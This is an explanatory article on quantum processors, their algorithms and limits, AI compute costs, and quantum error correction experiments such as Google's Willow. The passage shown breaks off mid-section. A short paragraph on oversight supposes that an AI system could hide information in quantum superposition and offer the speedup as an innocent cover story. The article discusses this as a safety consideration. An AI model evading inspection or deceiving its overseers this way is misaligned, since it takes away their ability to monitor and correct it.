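# Quantum processors and their effect on AI capability and safety

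## What a quantum processor is and what AI computing consists of

A quantum processor is a device that computes with quantum states in place of ordinary bits. For a few kinds of problem, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, it needs vastly fewer steps than any published method for an ordinary, or "classical", computer. For most other problems it offers a modest gain or none. Artificial intelligence runs on enormous numbers of classical chips. The question is whether quantum hardware could make AI systems more capable, and whether it would make them easier or harder to keep safe.

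Yuri Manin, Richard Feynman and Paul Benioff proposed quantum computing in the early 1980s. It stayed a small field until 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast quantum method for factoring. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on factoring being difficult. Hardware developed slowly. The lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (de Wolf, 2019; last updated August 2026) report that researchers built the first machine with two quantum bits in 1997 and that the most advanced machines now typically work with 100 to 200. Google's Willow chip, for example, has 105.

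### Qubits, gates and measurement

A bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, has a state of the form

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩

where |0⟩ and |1⟩ stand for the two classical values and a and b are numbers called amplitudes. Amplitudes can be negative, or even complex, so long as |a|² + |b|² = 1. Physicists call such a weighted combination a superposition. Nobody can look at the amplitudes themselves. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and the measurement destroys the superposition: after a result of 0 the qubit is simply in state |0⟩, and measuring it again gives 0 again.

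Between measurements a program changes the state by means of gates. A gate multiplies the list of amplitudes by a fixed matrix, one that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, and every gate has an inverse that undoes it. The Hadamard gate, H, acts on a single qubit:

H|0⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2
H|1⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2

Applying the Hadamard gate (H) to a qubit in state |0⟩ and then measuring it gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Applying H twice before measuring always gives 0, whereas tossing a coin a second time leaves the result just as random. The second gate adds the amplitudes from both halves of the superposition, giving ½ + ½ = 1 for |0⟩ and ½ − ½ = 0 for |1⟩. This reinforcing and cancelling of amplitudes is called interference, and every quantum speedup depends on it.

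Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11. The controlled-NOT gate flips the second qubit when the first is 1. Start with |00⟩, apply H to the first qubit and then the controlled-NOT to both, and the state becomes

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

Measurement now gives 00 or 11, each half the time, and never 01 or 10. The qubits are entangled, meaning that describing each one separately cannot reproduce the state of the pair. If they were independent, with amplitudes a and b for the first qubit and c and d for the second, 01 would have amplitude ad and 10 would have amplitude bc. Both would have to be zero, but then ac or bd, the amplitudes of 00 and 11, would be zero too. Two sealed envelopes holding copies of one coin toss result would also agree when opened, but the entangled pair's amplitudes can still interfere in later gates. Measuring one qubit sends no message to the other,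 however far apart they are.

Three gates, called Hadamard, controlled-NOT and T, can together approximate any quantum operation as closely as one likes. The Toffoli gate, which flips a third qubit when the first two are both 1, can reproduce any classical program. A quantum computer can therefore do whatever a classical one can, though each elementary step requires far more resources.

### Why a quantum computer does not try every answer at once

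The state of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes. For 300 qubits that is about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A single pass through a circuit can turn a superposition of all 2ⁿ inputs z into a superposition of all the pairs (z, f(z)) for some function f. Measuring the result gives only one of those pairs, at random, so a single run does not reveal the value of f for every input.

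But a measurement of n qubits yields only n bits. Measuring that superposition gives one random input and its value, and the rest is lost. A laptop could do the same by picking an input at random and computing f. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson treats the "all answers in parallel" picture as the basic error of popular accounts. He writes that a quantum algorithm has to arrange the interference so that contributions to each wrong answer cancel and contributions to the right one add up, even though the right answer isn't known in advance.

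The smallest example uses one qubit. Let f be a function that takes one bit and returns one bit, and suppose we only want to know whether f(0) equals f(1). A classical computer must evaluate f twice. A quantum computer prepares (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and then evaluates f once, flipping the sign of the amplitude for each input where f equals 1. If the two values agree, both signs are the same, and a final Hadamard gate returns the qubit to |0⟩. If they differ, the signs are opposite and the gate produces |1⟩. The interference gives one fact about the function as a whole, whether f(0) equals f(1), but not the individual values.

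A programmer cannot get around this limit by copying the final state and measuring the copies. The no-cloning theorem states that no quantum operation can duplicate an arbitrary unknown state. This is because gates act on each part of a superposition separately. A gate that copies |0⟩ to |00⟩ and |1⟩ to |11⟩ must turn (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 into (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, which is the entangled pair from above, not two independent copies. To learn the amplitudes, the programmer has to prepare and measure the state many times. *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research* (Sevilla and Moreno, 2019) notes that the number of repetitions needed to reconstruct a whole state grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

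Qubits' sensitivity to measurement is also the main engineering problem. Heat or a stray electric field can record information about a qubit, which has the same effect as measuring it and spoils the computation. Error correction across many physical qubits addresses this problem. Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Computers Cross Critical Error Threshold* describes how Willow's errors fell as the error-correcting code grew.

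### Quadratic and exponential speedups

How much faster a quantum computer is than a classical one depends on how the number of steps each needs grows with the size of the problem. A quadratic speedup reduces N steps to about √N. With an exponential speedup, the classical step count multiplies with each added bit of input, while the quantum count grows only as a modest power of the number of bits n, such as n².

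| Input size n, in bits | Checking all 2ⁿ cases | Quadratic speedup, 2^(n/2) | Exponential speedup, here n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 1,000 | 400 |
| 60 | 10¹⁸ | 10⁹ | 3,600 |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 10,000 |

The standard example of a quadratic speedup is the search algorithm Lov Grover published in 1996. It finds one marked item among N in about 0.79 × √N steps, so a million items take some 785 steps, where a classical search would need half a million on average. A search of four items uses two qubits and can be worked out by hand. All four amplitudes begin at ½. Evaluating the search condition flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude, giving ½, ½, −½, ½, with a mean of ¼. The algorithm then reflects every amplitude about that mean. The three unmarked amplitudes drop to 0 and the marked one rises to 1, so a measurement finds the marked item with certainty after one evaluation.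 Larger lists need more rounds, each adding a little to the marked amplitude, but too many rounds make it shrink again.

No quantum algorithm can search an unstructured list substantially faster than Grover's method. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, modelled such problems with randomly chosen black-box functions and proved that a quantum computer needs on the order of 2^(n/2) steps, which is what Grover's method takes. This limit matters for NP-hard problems, which include many tasks in scheduling, routing and circuit design and for which nobody has published a fast general method. *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* concludes from the same bound that brute-force search will not solve them in a reasonable time on either a quantum or a classical computer. De Wolf adds that the bound is evidence, not proof, that quantum computers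 cannot solve these problems quickly, because a cleverer algorithm might exploit some hidden structure. Most experts doubt that such an algorithm exists.

Quadratic speedups are also easy to lose in practice. Suppose one quantum step takes time C and one classical step takes time c. Searching N items then takes C√N on the quantum machine and cN on the classical one, so the quantum machine is faster only when N exceeds (C/c)². If its steps take a million times longer, N must exceed a trillion. Better classical algorithms make a quantum advantage even harder to achieve. Finding the shortest tour of 30 cities by brute force means checking about 10³¹ routes, and Grover's method would cut that to around 3 × 10¹⁵. A textbook classical method that builds tours up from shorter ones needs about 10⁹ steps times a modest factor, and Grover's method does not apply to it in any simple way.

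Shor's factoring algorithm is the standard example of an exponential speedup. It uses old number theory to find a number's factors from a repeating pattern of remainders. To factor 15, one can pick a number such as 7 and list the remainders when its powers are divided by 15: 1, 7, 4, 13, and then 1 again. The pattern repeats every four steps. Half of four is two, 7² leaves a remainder of 4, and the numbers on either side of that remainder, 3 and 5, are the factors. For a number hundreds of digits long, the repeat length, or period, can be so large that a classical computer cannot find it by listing remainders. A quantum computer puts the remainders of a huge range of powers into superposition and applies a Fourier transform, the operation that picks frequencies out of a sound wave. Amplitudes that do not fit the period cancel, and the measurement gives a number from which ordinary arithmetic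 recovers the period. The number of gates grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of digits.

That speedup is exponential relative to known classical methods. Nobody has proved that a fast classical method is impossible, and such a proof would also settle one of the central open questions of computer science. Rumours in late 2026 claimed that an AI laboratory had found a fast classical method, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported no public confirmation as of November 25. In a joint statement quoted in Tangermann's *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI later disclosed mathematical weaknesses in some internet cryptography and said these posed no immediate threat to the public.

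Exponential speedups seem to need a problem with the right mathematical structure, such as the periodicity that Shor's algorithm uses. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove a theorem that makes part of this precise, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured in 2009. The theorem implies that for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer cannot reduce the number of data look-ups by more than a polynomial factor on most inputs. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, stresses that the result is narrow. It has no effect on factoring or chemistry simulation, and some search problems on random data do allow exponential speedups.

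### What AI computing consists of

A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, consists mostly of matrix multiplications. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, multiplies that list by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and repeats these steps through many layers. The entries of the matrices are the model's parameters, or weights. A matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million of them, and multiplying a list of 10,000 numbers by it takes 100 million multiplications and about as many additions. These operations are mostly independent, so a chip can do thousands at the same time. AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips because they work this way.

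Engineers measure the work in FLOP, short for floating-point operations: single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. For training, the process that sets the weights, a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training needs per parameter for each token. Running a token through the network takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how each weight should change takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens needs roughly 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would take about 475 years to do this, and 10,000 such chips would take about 17 days. Using the finished model, which engineers call inference, needs only the first two FLOP per parameter for each token, but a popular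 model processes tokens for millions of people. The rule is approximate and leaves out, for example, the extra work of relating tokens to one another in very long texts.

A gate on n qubits also multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix, and the list has 2ⁿ entries, which is why people hope that quantum processors could take over this work. However, gates can apply only matrices that preserve total probability, while a network's weights can take any values and the network needs nonlinear steps between its layers. The program must also load the weights and data into the quantum state, and nobody can read out the full list at the end.

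### How quantum hardware could affect AI

Quantum processors could affect AI most directly through speed. A quantum algorithm that made training or inference faster would have a similar effect to adding more chips. Sevilla and Moreno see a quantum computer as an accelerator for methods that people already understand, and do not expect it to yield new ideas about how to build AI. They do worry that faster computation could favour cruder and more opaque designs that rely on brute-force search.

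Quantum processors could also affect AI more slowly, through scientific research. Those that simulate molecules and materials accurately could supply training data for scientific AI models or help to find better materials for classical chips. Attackers could also use a large enough machine running Shor's algorithm to break widely used encryption, including encryption that AI companies rely on to protect their models and communications.

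Quantum computing could make AI systems harder or easier to oversee. An overseer cannot inspect a quantum computation midway without disturbing it, and an AI system that kept information in superposition could give the quantum speedup as an innocent explanation. But if the overseer had a quantum computer and the AI system did not, the overseer could run checks that the system could not anticipate. Sevilla and Moreno judged in 2019 that these possibilities had little bearing on the safety research of the time, most of which concerned how to design an AI system's incentives rather than how to monitor its behaviour.

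## How quantum error correction works and what Willow showed

### Why errors are the limit

Physical qubits fail far too often to run the programs people want from quantum computers. In *Making quantum error correction work*, Google researchers Newman and Satzinger (2024) write that leading devices have a failure rate of at least one in every thousand operations, while most promising applications need billions or even trillions of operations. At one failure per thousand, a program of 1,000 operations has a 37% chance of finishing without a fault. The chance falls to about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 operations and is effectively zero for a million.

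The required error rate depends on the task. Google Research's *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2023) gives a range from one error per million operations to one per billion for circuits of industrial value. A review of chemistry applications, *Perspective on the Current State-of-the-Art of Quantum Computing for Drug Discovery*, puts some useful circuits at more than 10¹⁰ gates. Factoring a 2,048-bit number, a common size for encryption keys, needs error rates below 10⁻¹⁰ per logical operation, according to *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025).

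Google Research thought better physical qubits alone were unlikely to close a gap of three to six orders of magnitude. Error correction instead combines many imperfect qubits into one logical qubit that fails less often.

### Finding errors without reading the data

A classical computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. This doesn't work for qubits, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied (the no-cloning theorem) and measuring a qubit can destroy its state. Noise can also change a qubit's state by any small amount instead of flipping it.

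The simplest quantum code gets around these obstacles by checking only whether qubits agree. It spreads the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ over three qubits as

a|000⟩ + b|111⟩

which is a single entangled state and not three copies. The processor then measures two parities: whether the first and second qubits match, and whether the second and third match. If noise flips the middle qubit, the state becomes

a|010⟩ + b|101⟩

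and both comparisons now give "different". They do so in both halves of the superposition, so the results identify the middle qubit as the faulty one and reveal nothing about a or b. Flipping that qubit back restores the original state.

Small disturbances are no harder to correct than complete flips. Suppose noise rotates the middle qubit slightly, leaving a state with 99% weight on the original and 1% on the flipped version. Measuring the parities gives "same" 99% of the time, and the measurement itself restores the original state exactly. The other 1% of the time, it leaves a complete flip, which the code can repair.

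Qubits also undergo phase flips, which change a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into a|0⟩ − b|1⟩ and have no classical counterpart. The three-qubit code can't detect these, because a phase flip on any of the three qubits gives a|000⟩ − b|111⟩, in which neighbouring qubits still match. Detecting both bit flips and phase flips takes a second set of checks.

### The surface code, step by step

The surface code stores one logical qubit in a square grid of d × d data qubits. Another d² − 1 measure qubits sit between them, which check the data qubits for errors and hold none of the stored information. The total is 2d² − 1 physical qubits, or 17 for a 3 × 3 grid, 49 for 5 × 5 and 97 for 7 × 7.

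In every cycle, each measure qubit checks the data qubits next to it, four in the interior of the grid and two along the grid's edges. Half of the measure qubits detect bit flips. Each of these starts in state |0⟩, and a controlled-NOT gate from each neighbouring data qubit flips it if that data qubit is 1. Measuring it then gives 0 if the number of 1s is even and 1 if it is odd. The other half detect phase flips in the same way, with Hadamard gates added to turn differences of sign into differences between 0 and 1.

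The results of all these parity checks form the syndrome. Engineers look for results that change from one cycle to the next, and call each change a detection event. A bit flip on one data qubit in the middle of the grid changes the two bit-flip checks that touch it. If two adjacent data qubits flip, the check they share stays the same, because two flips leave the parity unchanged, and only the checks at the far ends of the pair change. A faulty reading of a measure qubit makes one check change and then change back a cycle later.

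A program on a classical computer, called the decoder, computes which errors most probably caused the pattern of detection events across the grid and over time. One standard method, minimum-weight perfect matching, joins the events in pairs by the most probable chains of errors. The control software can then record the inferred flips and adjust later measurement results to account for them, so the machine does not need to physically undo the errors.

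Decoding fails when too many errors fall in a line. In the three-qubit code, flips on the first and second qubits leave the first comparison unchanged and alter the second. A single flip of the third qubit would produce the same result. The decoder selects the single flip because it is more likely, and the correction flips the third qubit. All three qubits have now flipped, so the logical 0 has become a logical 1 and every check looks normal.

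The same thing happens in the surface code when a chain of flips runs from one edge of the grid to the opposite edge. The shortest such chain has d flips, so the side length of the grid is also the code distance. A code of distance d detects any d − 1 errors and corrects any (d − 1)/2, as *Logical quantum processor based on reconfigurable atom arrays* explains. The code can therefore correct one error at distance 3, two at distance 5 and three at distance 7.

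### The threshold

A bigger grid can repair more errors, but it also has more parts that can fail. Which effect wins depends on the physical error rate p. For the surface code the logical error rate follows, approximately,

p_L ≈ A (p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

where A is a constant and p_th is the threshold. The exponent is the smallest number of errors that can defeat the decoder, one more than it can repair. If errors strike independently, the chance of that many occurring together is proportional to p raised to that power. The number of ways to arrange them grows with the grid, and the threshold accounts for this growth.

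Increasing the distance by two halves the logical error rate if p is half the threshold, and doubles it if p is twice the threshold. *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), an introductory guide, calls encoding in the second case "self defeating". The suppression factor Λ is the logical error rate at distance d divided by the rate at distance d + 2, and by the formula it equals p_th / p.

The threshold depends on the decoder and the type of noise. Simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) place it between about 0.5% and 1.1% per gate. The best superconducting gates have error rates of about 0.1%, below that range, but slow measurements, idle qubits and unwanted interactions between neighbouring qubits add more errors. For years these extra errors outweighed the benefit of adding qubits. According to the American Physical Society, earlier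 attempts at error correction typically got worse as they grew.

### The Willow experiment

Google's quantum team reversed this trend in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024). The team ran the main experiment on the Willow chip, whose qubits are superconducting circuits. A distance-7 code used 49 data qubits, 48 measure qubits, and four more qubits that helped remove leakage, a fault in which a qubit rises to an energy level that represents neither 0 nor 1. To compare code sizes fairly, the team also ran nine distance-3 codes and four distance-5 codes on different parts of the same grid and averaged their results, since a single small code might have sat on an unusually good or bad patch of the chip.

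Each run began with a known logical state and went through up to 250 cycles of checks. The team then measured all the data qubits, decoded the record and compared the corrected value with the starting one. Each data point came from 100,000 repetitions. At distance 7, the logical error rate was 0.143% ± 0.003% per cycle. The fit across all three distances gave Λ = 2.14 ± 0.02, which implies error rates of roughly 0.31% at distance 5 and 0.65% at distance 3. These figures come from a neural-network decoder. A matching-based decoder gave Λ = 2.04 from the same experiment, so with either decoder the fitted error rate more than halved at each step up in distance.

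If a code is too small, it can be below threshold and still store a state less well than a single physical qubit. Willow's distance-7 code was large enough to do better than any physical qubit on its grid. Its logical qubit had a lifetime of 291 microseconds, compared with 119 for the best physical qubit and 85 for the median one.

The team also located the threshold on the hardware by deliberately adding errors. In normal operation, between 7.7% and 8.7% of the interior checks registered a detection event in each cycle. As the team added stronger errors, the logical error curves for the three distances crossed at a detection rate of around 20%. Below the crossing, logical errors fell with about 80% of the exponent that the formula predicts. The team suspects that correlated errors cause the shortfall. Leakage is one source of these, since a leaked qubit can disturb its neighbours for several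 cycles. In a comparison of distances 3 and 5, leakage removal cut detection events by only 12% but raised Λ by 35%.

A team at Hefei National Laboratory in China has since matched Google's demonstration of below-threshold storage at distance 7, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 王 (2026), *我国学者在量子纠错领域达到关键里程碑*. *Surface code scaling on heavy-hex superconducting quantum processors* (2025) gives a range of about 1.56 to 2.15 for the values of Λ published for such memories by October 2025.

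A quantum computer has to keep its error rate low for as long as a program runs, but the control pulses that drive superconducting qubits drift out of tune. Google's team recalibrated a 72-qubit sister chip several times during a 15-hour test in which Λ averaged 2.18. A program that runs for days cannot stop for recalibration. In *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025), Google researchers used the detection events as a training signal for software that adjusts more than a thousand control settings. This lowered the logical error rate by about another 20% on a chip that experts had already tuned. With that tuning and a better decoder, the distance-7 code reached a logical error rate of 0.077% per cycle, slightly more than half the 2024 figure.

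The researchers then made some settings drift artificially. The software kept the logical error rate 2.4 times steadier than fixed settings did, and 3.5 times steadier when it could adjust the decoder too. These tests used many short runs, each started afresh. The team has only simulated using the software during a single long computation, because it must keep trying slightly worse settings to learn, and those trials would add errors to the program in progress.

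### Decoding while the machine runs

The neural network behind the headline result decoded stored data after the experiment had finished. It took 24 microseconds per cycle, while Willow produces a new set of checks every 1.1 microseconds, so in a working computer it would fall further and further behind. Some logical operations, including T gates, depend on earlier measurement results that the decoder must first interpret. While the machine waits, it has to keep checking its qubits, which creates more data to decode, so the waits can grow exponentially.

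Google tested decoding at full speed by connecting a faster matching decoder to the 72-qubit chip and running a distance-5 code. The decoder kept up for a million cycles, or 1.1 seconds. It was somewhat less accurate, with a logical error rate of 0.35% per cycle, compared with 0.27% when the team later ran the same data through the neural network. Λ was still 2.0 ± 0.1.

A decoder can keep up with incoming measurements and still be slow to return its result. The decoder returned its result an average of 63 microseconds, or almost 60 cycles, after it received the last measurements. The delay doesn't harm a stored qubit, but each T gate that depends on an earlier result would have to wait for it. Ten billion consecutive delays of this length would total about a week. Newman and Satzinger expect the delay to grow with the size of the grid. A later neural decoder by Senior and colleagues processes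 distance-11 codes in under a microsecond per cycle, but its delay can be several hundred microseconds, and the team has not yet tried to reduce it.

### Bursts of errors

The scaling law assumes that errors occur independently. At the very low error rates that long programs need, rare events that hit many qubits together could cause more failures than ordinary faults do. A distance-7 surface code fails too often from ordinary faults for anyone to observe such low rates. Google therefore used repetition codes, which extend the three-qubit code above and protect against either bit flips or phase flips but not both. They need far fewer qubits, so a distance-29 code fit on the 72-qubit chip.

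The team ran it for 20 billion cycles, or 5.5 hours. Between distances 5 and 11, each increase of two in distance cut the logical error rate by a factor of 8.4. Beyond distance 15 the improvement slowed, and the error rate levelled off near 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle. Six large bursts of errors, about one an hour, caused this limit. Each affected about 30 neighbouring qubits and faded over roughly 400 microseconds. Google's previous chip had a burst about every ten seconds, which kept its error rate above about 10⁻⁶. Redesigned junctions in the newer chip's qubits removed most of that problem.

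At an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle, a logical qubit would last about three hours on average, and a larger code would not extend this. The team did not know what caused the remaining error bursts when it published the result. In *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025) identified ionizing radiation as a plausible cause. They monitored 60 qubits on a Willow chip every few microseconds and found that a radiation impact lowers the frequencies of many qubits at once, by up to 3 megahertz, for about a millisecond. A qubit at the wrong frequency steadily builds up phase errors. When the researchers ran a repetition code beside the monitored qubits, the code's error bursts coincided with the frequency shifts.

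Because the shifts change slowly, an extra control pulse halfway through a step can make the phase error of the second half cancel that of the first. With these pulses, an impact disturbed the code for about 10 microseconds instead of a millisecond. The remaining errors come from qubits that lose their energy straight after the impact, which the pulses cannot prevent. Kurilovich and colleagues caution that the method may not carry over directly to other codes, and they think further hardware changes will be crucial. The self-tuning software does not help with impacts because they end long before it can respond.

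### How many qubits a reliable logical qubit needs

Willow's two main figures are enough for an estimate of the cost of better logical qubits. Starting from the distance-7 error rate and dividing by Λ for every step of two gives

p_L(d) ≈ 0.00143 / 2.14^((d−7)/2)

Reaching an error rate of 10⁻⁶ requires a reduction by a factor of 1,430. Nine steps give only 2.14⁹ ≈ 940, so ten are needed, which give about 2,010. The distance is then 7 + 2 × 10 = 27, which requires 2 × 27² − 1 = 1,457 physical qubits. Google's team arrived at the same numbers. An error rate of 10⁻¹² requires a reduction by a factor of 1.43 billion, which takes 28 steps. That means distance 63 and 7,937 physical qubits for a single logical qubit.

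At 1.1 microseconds per cycle, an error rate of 10⁻⁶ means roughly one failure per second, and 10⁻¹² means one in about 13 days. This millionfold improvement in reliability takes only about five and a half times as many physical qubits. But the starting number is already large, and a hundred logical qubits at 10⁻¹² would need almost 800,000 physical qubits just to hold their data.

Better physical qubits reduce this overhead in two ways. Halving the physical error rate doubles Λ, so each step up in code distance cuts the logical error rate by twice the factor. By the scaling law, it also lowers the logical error rate at distance 7, the starting point, by a factor of 2⁴ = 16. The table applies the formula to several cases.

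| Hardware | Λ | Distance and physical qubits for 10⁻⁶ | Distance and physical qubits for 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willow, 2024 | 2.14 | 27 (1,457 qubits) | 63 (7,937 qubits) |
| Willow, 2025 | about 2.5 | 23 (1,057 qubits) | 53 (5,617 qubits) |
| Half the 2024 physical error rate | 4.28 | 15 (449 qubits) | 33 (2,177 qubits) |
| A quarter of the 2024 rate | 8.56 | 9 (161 qubits) | 23 (1,057 qubits) |

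The value of 2.5 for 2025 is an inference from the lower distance-7 error rate. This assumes the whole improvement came from better physical qubits, although the new decoder contributed. The last column also assumes that engineers can remove the bursts, because a floor at 10⁻¹⁰ would make an error rate of 10⁻¹² impossible at any distance.

These savings are probably somewhat too generous. Google's team calculates that halving physical errors would cut the logical error rate of a distance-27 code by four orders of magnitude, which matches the formula (2¹⁴ ≈ 16,000). If logical errors followed only 80% of the ideal exponent, as they did in the tests with added errors, the reduction would be closer to 2,400-fold. Simulations still support the general picture. Senior and colleagues modelled a chip that improves on Willow about as much as Willow improved on its predecessor, with Λ of roughly 5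 or more. In their simulation, a distance-23 code of 1,057 qubits reached a logical error rate of 7.3 × 10⁻¹¹ per cycle.

Trapped-ion hardware has already gone further than Willow. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, measured Λ of about 12 on a Quantinuum processor that uses ions as qubits, running a relative of the surface code. With 73 physical qubits at distance 7, they reached an error rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per cycle. By the formula above, Willow as it was in 2024 would need 1,057 qubits to match that. The ion result rests on three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could be around half or twice as high. Each cycle also takes on the order of a millisecond, about a thousand times longer than on Willow.

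### What the experiment left out

The Willow experiment stored one logical qubit in a known state and tested whether that state survived. It used no logical gates during storage and ran no algorithm on logical qubits. The random-circuit benchmark that Google announced at the same time ran on physical qubits without error correction. The chip was also too small to hold two interacting distance-7 logical qubits, since one took up almost all of it.

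Computation introduces errors that a memory test cannot measure. Errors from logical gates, preparing special states for T gates, moving data between logical qubits and decoder failures usually matter more than storage errors, according to *Quantum Technologies* (2026). The overhead figures above are therefore a minimum. They also hold only if a chip with thousands or millions of qubits would work as well as one with 105, which Newman and Satzinger treat as an open question and an immense engineering challenge. Google's *Our quantum hardware* describes Willow as a step toward a long-lived logical qubit, which it still lists as the company's next milestone.

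Work on logical operations has begun. In October 2026 Google published an experiment on Willow that cut errors about 40-fold in the states needed for T gates (Rojas, 2026, *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique*). In December the Hefei researchers and their partners published a set of logical gates on distance-3 surface codes, including one that entangles two logical qubits.

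## From protected memory to working computer

A quantum computer has to process data as well as store it. It must perform gates on logical qubits without letting errors build up, and fast enough to finish a program of millions of steps in hours or days.

### Gates between logical qubits

The most direct way to perform a logical gate is to apply a physical gate to every qubit in the code. For a controlled-NOT between two logical qubits, the machine applies a physical controlled-NOT between each qubit in one code block and its counterpart in the other. Each physical gate touches only one qubit per block, so a single fault puts at most one error into each block, which the code can correct. Engineers call such gates transversal. They suit trapped ions and neutral atoms because the machine can move those qubits next to one another.

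Superconducting qubits can't move, and each usually connects only to its neighbours, so machines that use them rely on lattice surgery. Two surface-code patches lie side by side, and the machine adds parity checks across the gap between them. Together, the results show whether the two logical qubits match without revealing the value of either. A controlled-NOT gate requires two of these joint measurements, a third logical qubit as an intermediary, and corrections that depend on the results. One misread check would give the wrong answer, so the machine repeats each joint measurement about as many times as the code distance.

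Lattice surgery works on real chips, but so far only with small codes. Wang and Li (2026), in *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations*, entangled two distance-3 logical qubits. Their error rates were 3.7% and 2.8% per cycle, even after the team discarded runs with leakage. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) describes controlled-NOT, Hadamard and phase gates on a 107-qubit chip, with repeated error checks and no discarded runs.

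Trapped ions have much lower logical error rates. Lavasani and colleagues ran sequences of up to 209 random two-qubit operations on Quantinuum's Helios processor, with a round of error checks after every seven. The error rate per operation was about 7 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 5, against 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the same kind of sequence on unprotected qubits. At distance 3 it was 7 × 10⁻⁴, only slightly lower than on unprotected qubits.

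All of these are Clifford gates, the family that the Hadamard, phase and controlled-NOT gates generate. A classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit that contains only Clifford gates, so a quantum speedup requires a gate outside this family, such as the T gate or the Toffoli gate. No error-correcting code allows a complete set of gates to be performed transversally. In the surface code and most of its relatives, the T gate is the one that can't be performed this way.

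### Magic states

The T gate leaves the amplitude of |0⟩ alone and multiplies the amplitude of |1⟩ by ω, a complex number whose square is i. A machine can produce this effect using only Clifford gates and measurements if it has an extra logical qubit in the state

(|0⟩ + ω|1⟩)/√2

which physicists call a magic state, or T state. Suppose the data qubit is in state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. A controlled-NOT from the data qubit to the magic qubit gives

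[(a|0⟩ + ωb|1⟩)|0⟩ + (ωa|0⟩ + b|1⟩)|1⟩]/√2

with the magic qubit written last. The machine then measures the magic qubit. If the result is 0, the data qubit is left in a|0⟩ + ωb|1⟩, exactly as if a T gate had acted on it. If the result is 1, the machine applies a phase gate, which multiplies the amplitude of |1⟩ by i. This gives the same state up to an overall factor that no measurement can detect.

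The measurement destroys the magic state, so every T gate uses up a fresh one. A Toffoli gate uses up a related three-qubit state, which a machine can make from several T states.

Making T states with low error rates takes many qubits. A machine usually starts with a T state on one physical qubit and then encodes it, so the logical state's error rate is close to the hardware's. Distillation lowers the error rate by combining many poor copies. A common recipe takes 15 T states with error rate p, checks them against one another, and produces one with an error rate of about 35p³. Starting from p = 10⁻³, one round gives 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ and a second round, with 225 initial states, gives about 10⁻²¹, provided the Clifford gates involved are reliable enough. Each of the 15 inputs occupies a logical qubit, which is itself made of many physical qubits. *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026), a review,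 credits the first distillation with logical neutral-atom qubits, in July 2025, to the company QuEra with Harvard and MIT.

A newer method called cultivation does most of the preparation of a T state in one small code. The machine encodes a noisy T state in seven qubits and runs a logical test that a perfect T state always passes. It discards the attempt if that test or any error check fails, and otherwise moves the state into a larger code. Liao, Schutzman and colleagues tested this on IBM's Nighthawk processor in *Magic state cultivation with lattice-surgery escape on superconducting hardware* (2026). They kept 25% of attempts and found six errors in 300,462 kept attempts, an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Google's earlier cultivation experiment on Willow had almost ten times the error rate and kept about a third as large a share of attempts. The two teams' circuits are nearly the same up to this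 point, so Liao and colleagues credit much of the improvement to newer hardware.

The T state loses much of this quality when it moves to the larger code, a distance-5 surface code. After the transfer and ten more rounds of checks, keeping the state's fidelity (its closeness to a perfect T state) above 99% required discarding about 95% of attempts. An error of up to 1% is far too high for a program with 100 million T gates, which needs error rates of about 10⁻⁸.

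Discarding attempts is acceptable here because the machine prepares T states separately and adds them to the program only after they have passed. However, it takes extra time and qubits. If 5% of attempts succeed, each T state takes 20 attempts on average, and the machine must prepare many at once if the program needs them quickly. Liao and colleagues note that T-state factories use a substantial share of the qubits and running time in many fault-tolerant programs, including those for factoring and quantum chemistry. This is why engineers usually measure a program's length in T or Toffoli gates.

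### Decoders and logical clock speed

Half of all T gates need the phase correction, so the decoder's speed and delay, described above for Willow, limit how fast a program can run.

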